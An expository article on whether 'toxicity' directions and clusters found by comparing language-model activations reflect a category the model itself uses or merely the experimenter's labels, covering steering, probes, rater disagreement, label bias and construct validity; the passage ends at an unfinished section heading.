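# Do "toxicity" clusters found by comparing activations show a model's own category, or only the experimenter's label?

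## How comparing activations produces a cluster named "toxic"

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have compared the activations for toxic comments (insults, threats, obscenity, attacks on identity groups) with those for harmless comments, and have found directions and clusters that they call "toxic". Does such a result show a category the model itself uses to sort text, or only the label people gave the comments beforehand?

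Engineers use these results to detect abusive text while a model is still processing it, and to make a model write less of it. Both uses can work reasonably well even if no one has established what the direction represents, so their success doesn't show whether "toxicity" is the model's own category or only the experimenter's label.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer of the model adds to that list, based partly on the lists for other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A 50-token comment therefore produces 1,600 activations, one for each token at each layer.

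Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Two activations can then be near each other or far apart, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Training determines the numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings beforehand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a given direction stands for, if anything.

In models of this kind, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "You are a delight to work with, said nobody ever", the activation for "delight" cannot reflect the final words, "said nobody ever", which turn the compliment into an insult. Only the last token has access to the whole sentence, so the choice of which tokens to record determines how much of the text the recording can reflect.

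### From labelled comments to a direction

The comparison starts with a contrast set, which is two groups of texts, one labelled as having a property and one labelled as lacking it. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) took 2,000 comments labelled toxic and 2,000 with no toxicity label of any kind from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments. Makarov cut each comment off at 128 tokens, ran it through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and recorded the activations at layer 13.

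The next step is to choose which of these activations to use. Makarov dropped the first token of each comment and any token with an abnormally large activation, then tried three options: averaging the remaining activations into one point per comment, keeping up to 16 of them as separate points, and keeping only the last.

Then comes the subtraction. Write $\mu_{\text{toxic}}$ for the average activation of the toxic group and $\mu_{\text{non-toxic}}$ for the average of the other. The difference of means is

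$$u = \mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{non-toxic}}$$

and this $u$ is a toxicity direction. (Makarov subtracts in the opposite order, so that adding the result moves an activation away from toxicity. The line is the same and the arrow points the other way.) Whatever the two groups have in common on average, such as English grammar or the general tone of online comments, cancels out. Whatever differs between them on average stays in, whether or not it has anything to do with the label.

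To score a new text, one multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in $u$ and adds up the results (the dot product). A high score means that the activation lies far in the direction of $u$. The usual dividing line is the midpoint between the two groups' mean scores. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) rescales the scores so that this midpoint is 0, the mean of the positive group is +1 and the mean of the other is −1. The paper also measures how well a direction separates the two groups with $d'$, the gap between their mean scores divided by the typical spread within a group. Computing $d'$ takes little extra work once the direction is known, so the paper uses it to choose which layer to work at. In tests on five behaviours, which did not include toxicity, trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ recovered most of the effect that a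 search through 22 layers could find.

### Other ways to get a direction or a cluster

The difference of means is the simplest of several ways to find a direction. If each toxic sentence is paired with a harmless counterpart, one can subtract the activations within each pair and take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. One can also train a probe, a small classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation to predict the label, and use the weights as the direction.

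*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares these options and proves that the mean of the paired differences is the single shift that moves negative examples onto their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. The principal component can do badly because it depends on variation among the differences, and there would be none if every pair differed by the same vector. The theorem is only about fit to the pairs supplied, so it holds even if somebody has labelled them wrongly.

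In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained a small toxicity probe on 1,400 online comments, using the activation of the last token in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Depending on the layer, the probe classified 74% to 78% of unseen comments correctly. It scored "Thanks for sharing, the recipe looks great." at 0.025 out of 1 and "Shut up, you are a worthless idiot." at 0.991. The sentences differ in hostility, but also in gratitude, insulting vocabulary and subject, so we can't tell from the scores which difference the probe picked up. Khatri describes the probe as a demonstration of software and "not a toxicity detector".

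K-means is a clustering algorithm that divides points into $k$ groups without using labels, so that each point lies close to the average of its own group. One can run it with $k=2$ on a mix of toxic and non-toxic texts, take the difference between the two group averages as a direction, and then check which group contains more of the toxic texts. Makarov instead ran k-means separately on the toxic and the non-toxic comments, with 4 or 32 clusters each. Every cluster on the toxic side is therefore called toxic because of the label, and Makarov states that the study did not check whether toxic activations form distinct regions.

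Other methods pick out individual neurons, the small units inside a layer. *SGM* (2025), which deals with models that handle both images and text, rates each neuron by the probability that a random toxic example activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one, so a rating of 0.5 is chance level. Neurons rated above a cut-off form the toxic set, and the method reduces the output of higher-rated neurons more. For example, it multiplies the output of a neuron rated 0.9 by 0.2.

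These methods don't reliably find the same direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 post, tried most of them on pairs of sentences describing more and less pleasant situations. The classifier's direction was the most accurate at telling the sentences apart, at about 83%, but it had low similarity to all the others and did worse at changing what the model wrote when applied in later layers. The researchers suspected that the classifier had picked up correlations that helped with those sentences but had little to do with the model's output.

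### Steering and ablation

Unlike scoring, which only reads activations, steering changes them. While the model writes, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to each activation, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Makarov gave Gemma-2-2B 3,000 fairly toxic openings and steered its continuations towards the non-toxic side. At strength 3, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.167 to 0.025, but the text became somewhat less fluent. The scores came from a classifier trained on Jigsaw data, so the direction and the classifier used to evaluate it relied on the same source of labels.

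Ablation means removing something and observing what changes. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it, so that every text scores zero on that direction. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent to a model's weights, so that parts of each layer could no longer write along a small set of "toxic" directions. The toxicity score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, dropped from 0.452 to 0.253. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.462, so the drop depended on which directions were removed, but this doesn't establish that "toxicity" is the right name for them.

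### A model with two numbers

A toy example shows how a direction's label can fit the test data and still be wrong. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Hostility adds (1, 0) to a text's activation, profanity adds (0, 2), and nothing else affects it. A contrast set has equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. All the toxic texts are hostile, and 80% are profane. None of the non-toxic texts are hostile, and 10% are profane.

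The toxic group averages (1, 1.6) and the non-toxic group (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is (1, 1.4). Toxicity in this collection is the same as hostility, but the direction gives more weight to profanity. The mean scores are 3.24 and 0.28, so the threshold, halfway between them, is 1.76.

| Kind of text | Activation | Share of toxic group | Share of non-toxic group | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
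| Hostile and profane | (1, 2) | 80% | 0% | 3.8 | toxic |
| Hostile, politely worded | (1, 0) | 20% | 0% | 1 | non-toxic |
| Friendly, profane | (0, 2) | 0% | 10% | 2.8 | toxic |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0% | 90% | 0 | non-toxic |

The direction correctly classifies 80% of the toxic texts and 90% of the others, an accuracy of 85%. Its $d'$ is about 3, close to the value Hundia and colleagues use to illustrate good separation. Although the direction succeeds by the usual measures, it classifies "That was bloody brilliant, well done" as toxic, with a score of 2.8, and "I know which school your daughter goes to" as non-toxic, with a score of 1. More data would not help, since a million comments with the same proportions would give the same direction.

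A probe could do better here, because hostility alone separates the two groups perfectly and training could find that. The probe loses this advantage if profanity becomes a complete confound (a property that differs between the groups along with the labelled one), so that every toxic text is profane and no non-toxic text is. The difference of means is then (1, 2), which classifies texts from this collection with 100% accuracy but still gives friendly swearing a score of 4, above the threshold of 2.5. No classifier could learn from these texts whether the label was meant for hostility or profanity.

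K-means does worse on the original collection. Profanity moves a text twice as far as hostility does, so with $k=2$ the algorithm divides the texts into profane and not profane. In the profane cluster, 89% of the texts are toxic, so an experimenter who looked up the labels would naturally call it the toxicity cluster.

Real probes make errors much like the one with friendly swearing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes trained to spot harmful requests, a related task. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

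### Where human choices enter

The arithmetic is mechanical, but people make decisions at four points around it, and the first is how to define "toxic". Khatri counted a comment as toxic if its crowd-sourced toxicity score was at least 0.5, and as non-toxic otherwise. *GAPS* (2026), which used a different collection, had the same cutoff for toxic texts but counted a text as non-toxic only if it scored below 0.2. A text that scores 0.3 is non-toxic under Khatri's rule and excluded under the *GAPS* rule. Excluding the middle scores probably makes the two groups easier to separate, and it also removes the texts annotators are most likely to disagree about.

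The direction also depends on which texts someone picks. The 80% and 10% in the toy case are properties of the collected comments, not of the model. If the collector had found enough friendly swearing and polite threats to make profanity equally common in both groups, the second number would have been zero, and the same model would have yielded the direction (1, 0).

The comparison text matters as much as the toxic text. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, note that "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite property, or with "This film lasts two hours", which lacks the property. Toxic text could be compared with affectionate or neutral text, for example. When no matched texts are available, a common shortcut is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset,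 according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, show that such choices affect the result. They built one steering direction for GPT-2 Small from non-toxic comments and another from "loving" text, subtracting the average activation for general text in both cases. Both directions lowered the toxicity of the model's output, so someone who saw only the toxicity scores could have called either one a detoxification direction. But the loving direction lowered toxicity more and also made the writing markedly more positive, which the non-toxic direction hardly did.

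With a difference of means, the result usually takes its name from the label without anyone deciding on it. Duan and colleagues had to decide which directions to call toxic, because their method produces many candidates from 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. They translated each candidate into the words it most promotes and counted how many of those appear on a list of bad words. Candidates with a high enough count went into the "toxic subspace". They note that any other signal of toxicity, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list. A different signal could select different directions, which would still be called toxic. Under the bad-words rule, the profanity axis of the two-number model would count as toxic, but the hostility axis would not.

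## What human labels of toxicity measure

A toxicity direction depends on the labels in its contrast set, and people produced those labels by reading comments and choosing an answer on a form. Their answers are measurements, so they can be wrong. A rater may misread a joke, mistake a dialect for rudeness, or answer a slightly different question from the one the researcher intended.

### Jigsaw's definition and rating form

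Much of the data comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the comment collection that Makarov used. Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 that scores text for toxicity. The service's web page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, and researchers have since looked for these attributes inside language models.

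The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions let raters call a comment toxic for either reason. A rater could therefore mark a rude joke as toxic even if everyone in the thread enjoyed it, although the joke wouldn't meet the public definition.

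*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw labelled 1.8 million comments from online forums. Each rater chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The public version of the data, documented on TensorFlow's *civil comments* page, stores toxicity as the share of a comment's raters who called it toxic. This score measures agreement among raters, though it is easily read as severity. A score of 0.4 could belong to a comment that everyone finds borderline, or to one that four people in ten find vile and the other six find harmless.

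Perspective's scores come from a model trained on ratings like these, but they have to be interpreted differently. Perspective API's front page describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic. Real discussions contain a much smaller share of toxic text. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic collection, it would mean a chance of about 17% in Borkan and colleagues' data, where only 8% of comments are toxic. The odds of 7 to 3 would be multiplied by 8/92, which gives about 1 to 5.

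### One comment, two majority labels

In an invented example, three LGBTQ+ raters and three other raters score the comment "Calling all old queers: the bus to the seaside leaves at nine" on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5. A score above 3 counts as a vote for "toxic".

| Raters | Ratings | Votes for "toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 1, 2, 4 | 1 of 3 | non-toxic |
| Others | 2, 4, 5 | 2 of 3 | toxic |
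| All six | mean 3.0 | 3 of 6 | tie |

The two groups give the comment opposite labels, and the pooled label depends on how the researcher combines their ratings. The comment is non-toxic if the researcher averages the ratings and counts a mean above 3 as toxic, but it is toxic if the researcher requires only that the share of toxic votes be at least 0.5, the cutoff Khatri used.

Recruitment also affects the label. If each group's votes are typical of it, the expected share of toxic votes is 0.63 when nine in ten raters come from the second group and 0.37 when nine in ten come from the first. This comment could therefore fall on either side of a contrast set, depending on who signed up as a rater.

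### How much raters disagree

The example follows the design of a real dataset, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), in which 828 people in the United States rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post had three raters from the group it was about and three from outside it. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders chose "toxic" more often, except on posts about Asians, where they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. When the researchers put a post into a conversation, some labels changed, in different directions for different groups.

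Some of that 27.5% must be chance, because three people are a small panel. If 30% of a group would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn from that group would reach opposite majorities about a third of the time. But the two sides' ratings differed by more than chance would produce. The researchers treat the ratings from inside the group as correct. Existing moderation tools matched those ratings only 63.6% of the time on average.

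Raters' beliefs can matter more than their demographic group. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Attitudes were only very weakly associated with ratings of posts in African American English, and Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. The study used only 15 hand-picked posts, but a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters found a similar pattern for anti-Black posts. In the second study, conservative raters did find posts in African American English more offensive.

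In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders flagged more, but the tasks were different. The survey used random comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, whereas the *ModelCitizens* raters judged whether a post about a particular group would be toxic to that group. The two findings could both be true, because someone can be quick to notice abuse in general and still recognise friendly talk about their own community.

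In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined why ratings split in four datasets. They measured how far each comment's ratings formed two separate peaks, and tested whether grouping raters by gender, race or another trait explained the split better than grouping them at random. Grouping by gender or race consistently did. But in the two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some comments stayed split in every possible group of three or more raters, so no trait could explain the disagreement. The researchers estimate that a reliable analysis needs up to 20 raters per comment.

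These effects can be small. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled election-related posts. Their political ideology was associated with whether they chose the label "hate speech", but the strength of the association was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most other associations were weaker. Raters also disagree for other reasons. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorts a sample of its annotators' disagreements by cause, and the categories include plain error and cases where both answers are correct. So a rater's identity doesn't determine the label, but it can affect the label in borderline cases, which set the line between toxic and non-toxic.

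### Dialect and identity words

Split votes show where raters disagree, but they don't reveal a habit that most raters share. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They found that the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the first wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

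"Inoffensive" here means that the raters had labeled the tweets inoffensive, so the classifier exaggerated a tendency already in its training labels. Dialect played the same role as profanity did in the two-number model. A platform that hid every comment the classifier flagged would hide a lot of ordinary speech, even though nobody intended to suppress it.

In an experiment on 1,351 tweets, the same researchers told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in. These raters were less likely to say that a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, with an average answer of 0.44 instead of 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The text was identical, so the label must partly measure what raters know about the speaker. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews later evidence that supports this, from a study of tweets by prominent American drag queens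 in which a widely used scoring service rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Identity words cause a similar problem even if every rater is right. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so about half the comments containing the word must have been toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

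The team added to the collection 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained identity words. Performance improved slightly on test sentences with identity words and hardly changed on ordinary comments. The team did not relabel any comments, so at least part of the fault lay in which comments the collection contained.

The problem was hard to remove from Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared two versions on simple test sentences. More often than not, the first version gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. A later version ranked such pairs correctly 91% of the time, but improved much less on real comments of all lengths. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a sentence agreeing with a previous comment scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it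 began "As a French man".

### What happened when a field relied on one tool

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model's categories for the same excerpts matched about 80% of the time, so the exact counts are slightly uncertain, but the survey's main criticisms don't depend on them.

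One complaint is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Anyone comparing a new detoxification method with an older published result could have mistaken the effect of the update for an improvement in the method.

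Researchers also used Perspective's scores for concepts it was not built to measure, such as political incivility or hate speech. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no cutoff brought its agreement with human judgements of incivility above 0.33 on the F1 scale, where 1 means finding every uncivil tweet and flagging no others. Its scores were also inconsistent across languages. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic.

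The most serious complaint is circularity, because researchers used Perspective to label datasets, to filter the text that language models learn from, and to grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless dialect as toxic, a developer who filters with it removes text in that dialect, and the resulting model writes less of it. Grading the model with Perspective then makes this loss look like an improvement. Makarov's use of Jigsaw labels for both steering and scoring was a milder form of this problem.

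Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against concluding that closed competitors are better. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service ends on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old text to check a published result, although Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts. Jigsaw's human-labelled comments are publicly available separately, so researchers can still build contrast sets from them.

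### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to measures computed from a model's numerical representations of text. The title refers to the habit of naming a convenient geometric quantity, such as the distance between two texts, after a social concept without enough checking. A score along a toxicity direction is one such quantity.

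One kind of evidence for a measure is convergent validity, which means that the measure agrees with an independent measure of the same concept. For toxicity, one could compare Jigsaw's labels with those of a separate panel using a different rating form. This agreement is limited, because a score can't agree with human ratings much better than the ratings agree with each other. In *ModelCitizens*, agreement between raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group a post was about, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

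A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't simply follow something else, such as topic, style or dialect. The tweet classifiers lacked it. Li and colleagues use a toxicity example to show why a high correlation with human labels can't replace discriminant validity. If raters and a classifier both react to African American English, they will agree because of dialect rather than toxicity.

A measure has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome it ought to predict. Under Jigsaw's definition, toxic comments should make people leave, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Time on a site differs from staying in a conversation, and some people may leave while others stay to argue. Still, the result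 makes it hard to treat "drives people away" as a property of the text alone.

To see how often researchers check these things, Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text.

| Form of validity | Shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Their own demonstration shows that the discriminant test can be hard to interpret. They built a score for gratitude and found that a text's topic alone accounted for 78% of the score's variation. This doesn't necessarily count against the score, because they measured topic by vocabulary, and "thanks" is a good sign of gratitude. Insults raise the same difficulty for toxicity because they are part of the concept. A researcher therefore has to decide which words belong to toxicity and which merely accompany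 it before testing whether a score can tell them apart.

### Fitting the concept and fitting the model

All these checks test whether the label matches what people mean by toxicity, not whether it matches a category that the model uses. A label can match either one without matching the other.

A model's classification can differ from a human label even when the label is good. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, trained a classifier on the Wikipedia labels and reached 93% accuracy, though always answering "non-toxic" would have reached about 90%. Inserting one word from a list of ten that the classifier relied on raised a harmless comment's toxicity probability by 41 percentage points on average. Another comment used a swearword for emphasis while praising a basketball player. The human label was "non-toxic",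 which is surely right, but the classifier called it toxic. There is less reason to assume that an ordinary language model divides comments where the raters did, because it learns to predict text without toxicity labels, whereas this classifier was trained on them.

An inaccurate label can also match the model's own category. Suppose raters mark a dialect as toxic, and a language model has learned from millions of web pages whose writers react to the dialect in the same way. The model might then have an internal category that covers both abuse and the dialect, and a direction built from the raters' labels might accurately identify that category. Correcting the labels to fit what toxicity means would make them match the model's category less well.

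## What it would mean for a model to have its own category of toxicity

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". In that sense every language model represents toxicity, because every toxic comment produces activations. To have its own category of toxicity, a model must also have an internal state that separates toxic text from other text, and its later layers must respond to that state in much the same way wherever it occurs. The category's boundary is then where the model's processing changes, which may not be where the raters' answers change.

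Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, while coherence and uniformity require the state to work consistently across phrasings and subjects. A state can meet any of these standards to varying degrees.

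### Information

A state carries information about toxicity if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about whether the text is toxic. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state. Harding's practical test is whether a probe can predict the property from the activations of texts outside its training set.

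This standard is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not any system interprets them. In the two-number model from earlier, knowing only whether a text is profane removes about 40% of the uncertainty about its label, so a state that tracks only profanity would meet the standard.

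Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same difficulty for truth. Researchers can only test a truth probe on statements they are sure are true or false, and on those statements "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify online". Toxicity contrast sets have a similar weakness if they leave out disputed comments, because the clear cases that remain may be toxic, rude, emotional and addressed to a particular person all at once.

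### Use

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a printed map of Toronto to explain why carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. The map carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that made it. It represents the streets and not the ink because people use the information about streets to find their way around. Likewise, an activation might carry information about toxicity that the later layers never use.

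Harding's test for use is a demanding kind of ablation. The experimenter removes information about one property, changes information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "The man with the children" should give "is" a higher probability than "are". If the experimenter removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should give the two words similar probabilities. A switch from "is" to "was" would also change the output, but it would not be evidence about singular and plural.

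For toxicity, one could have a model predict whether a forum moderator will remove a comment. Erasing the toxicity information should make the model less certain about the decision but leave its grammar and its predictions about the comment's topic intact. If its predictions about swearwords also change, the experiment hasn't separated toxicity from profanity.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) derives several tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be. The models tested met a number of the criteria but failed the ones about causation.

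### Error

Fodor also raised a problem that Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to neural networks. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. We would like to call the second case a mistake, but the state's causes are equally consistent with it representing "dog, or horse in bad light", which would make it correct both times.

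A state that becomes active for both insults and quoted insults raises the same problem. It might represent toxicity and misrepresent the quotations as toxic, or it might correctly represent the presence of insulting words in both. More measurements of when it becomes active won't settle which it represents. Landau and Keren turn to theories that tie a state's content to its function, which includes what later parts of the system do with it.

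Suppose a user writes, "My manager called me a worthless idiot. How should I reply?" The candidate state becomes active, and the model warns the user about abusive language. Harding's test is to correct the state by setting it to the value it would have for a harmless message, and change nothing else. If the model then gives useful advice, this is evidence that the state misrepresented the message and that the error led to the bad response. If the model still gives the warning, something else caused it.

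Models' behaviour provides evidence of such errors. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on replies that quote hateful or false claims in order to rebut them. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for hateful statements. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had made this mistake, compared with 4.5% of the others. We would expect this difference if a mistaken internal state caused the flags. But the study examined only the models' answers, so it can't rule out that some replies were simply harder to judge in both tasks.

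Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for error redundant for truth, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. The criterion is still useful for toxicity because it helps show which property a state represents. If a state becomes active for a quoted swearword, that is correct if the state represents profanity but may be an error if it represents toxicity.

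### Consistency across contexts

Some apparent categories disappear when the wording changes. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A toxicity state should likewise distinguish "You are an idiot" from "Nobody could call you an idiot", and respond to threats that contain no rude words.

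Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are a harder test because the same word can be friendly or abusive. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that giving moderation models an explicit definition of reclaimed use lowered their estimated probability of a violation for friendly and abusive uses alike. Accuracy improved most for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, but only because most of the test cases were reclaimed uses, which it had flagged too often. That improvement doesn't show that the model had a category of toxicity that depends on context.

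Researchers require consistency partly for their own convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model could keep track of truth using a different internal state for each subject, and that it would then have beliefs of a sort. But no single direction would capture them. The same could be true of a model that handles insults, threats and slurs separately.

### Six possibilities behind one direction

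Suppose that a model has several internal categories, and that category $k$ adds a vector $v_k$ to a text's activation whenever it is active. If it is active for a share $p_k$ of the toxic group and a share $q_k$ of the non-toxic group, the difference of means is

$$u = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, v_k$$

A sum of vectors is a single vector, so the calculation returns one direction no matter how many categories contribute. The sum is zero only if every category is equally common in both groups or the contributions cancel out.

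In an invented contrast set, the toxic group is 50% insults, 30% attacks on identity groups and 20% threats, and 80% of its texts are profane. In the non-toxic group, 20% of the texts are unpleasant for another reason, such as news of a fatal accident, and 10% are profane. The table gives the results for six possible models. For each model, $v$ is the direction that model uses, and the accuracy is for a threshold halfway between the group means.

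| What the model has | Active in toxic group | Active in non-toxic group | Difference of means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A category that matches the label | 100% | 0% | $1.0\,v$ | 100% |
| A broader one: unpleasant text | 100% | 20% | $0.8\,v$ | 90% |
| A narrower one: insults | 50% | 0% | $0.5\,v$ | 75% |
| A proxy: profanity | 80% | 10% | $0.7\,v$ | 85% |
| Three unconnected categories: insults, identity attacks, threats | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0% each | $0.5\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2 + 0.2\,v_3$ | 100% |
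| A category for what people would call toxic | 100% | 0% | $1.0\,v$ | 100% |

An experimenter would report a toxicity direction in every case. Three of the six models give perfect accuracy, including one that has no general category of toxicity at all. (The calculation for that model assumes that its three vectors have the same length and are at right angles.)

Even if the model's category matches the label, the direction can still include features unrelated to toxicity. Kumar et al. (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use features unrelated to the concept even when the concept's features alone would be enough for 100% accuracy.

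An experimenter could detect a broader category, such as unpleasantness, by changing the comparison texts. If every non-toxic text were unpleasant too, the category would be equally active in both groups and the direction would vanish. A narrower category would leave a pattern in the errors. For example, the direction in the table misses all the threats and identity attacks, but someone who looked only at the overall accuracy of 75% might attribute those errors to noise.

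A proxy for toxicity could be style as well as vocabulary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features (internal components that respond to particular patterns) behind several probes. One feature in the toxicity circuit responds about equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect review style. Another appears to respond to well-formed analytic prose and counts as evidence against toxicity.

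The proxy may even be a property of the model's possible answers rather than of the text. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions named after concepts track how a model's probability is spread over its possible answers. Breaking the usual link between the concept labels and the answers weakened or reversed the directions' apparent effects in some conditions. For example, a toxicity direction from a chat model might partly reflect the model's tendency to answer toxic prompts with the same few refusals.

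One could look for unconnected categories by building separate contrast sets for insults, threats and identity attacks. The fifth model in the table would give three directions at right angles, whereas a model with one general category would give roughly the same direction each time. Duan and colleagues found that the leading "toxic" directions of different layers in GPT-2 were only sometimes similar, which may point to several categories. When translated into words, two directions from the middle layers gave mostly swearwords, an early one gave mainly sexual words, and one of the last gave words such as "and" and "the". This translation is less dependable for early layers, because their activations still have to pass through the rest of the model.

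A category for what people would call toxic is the hardest kind to distinguish from a mere match with the labels, because the labels also record what people called toxic. One test is to keep the text the same and change who is judging it. In the invented example of the seaside bus, two groups of raters reached opposite verdicts on one comment. If the prompt says which group is judging the comment, a state that represents people's verdicts should change with the group, while a state that represents a fixed standard of toxicity should stay the same.

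### Reasons to expect a match

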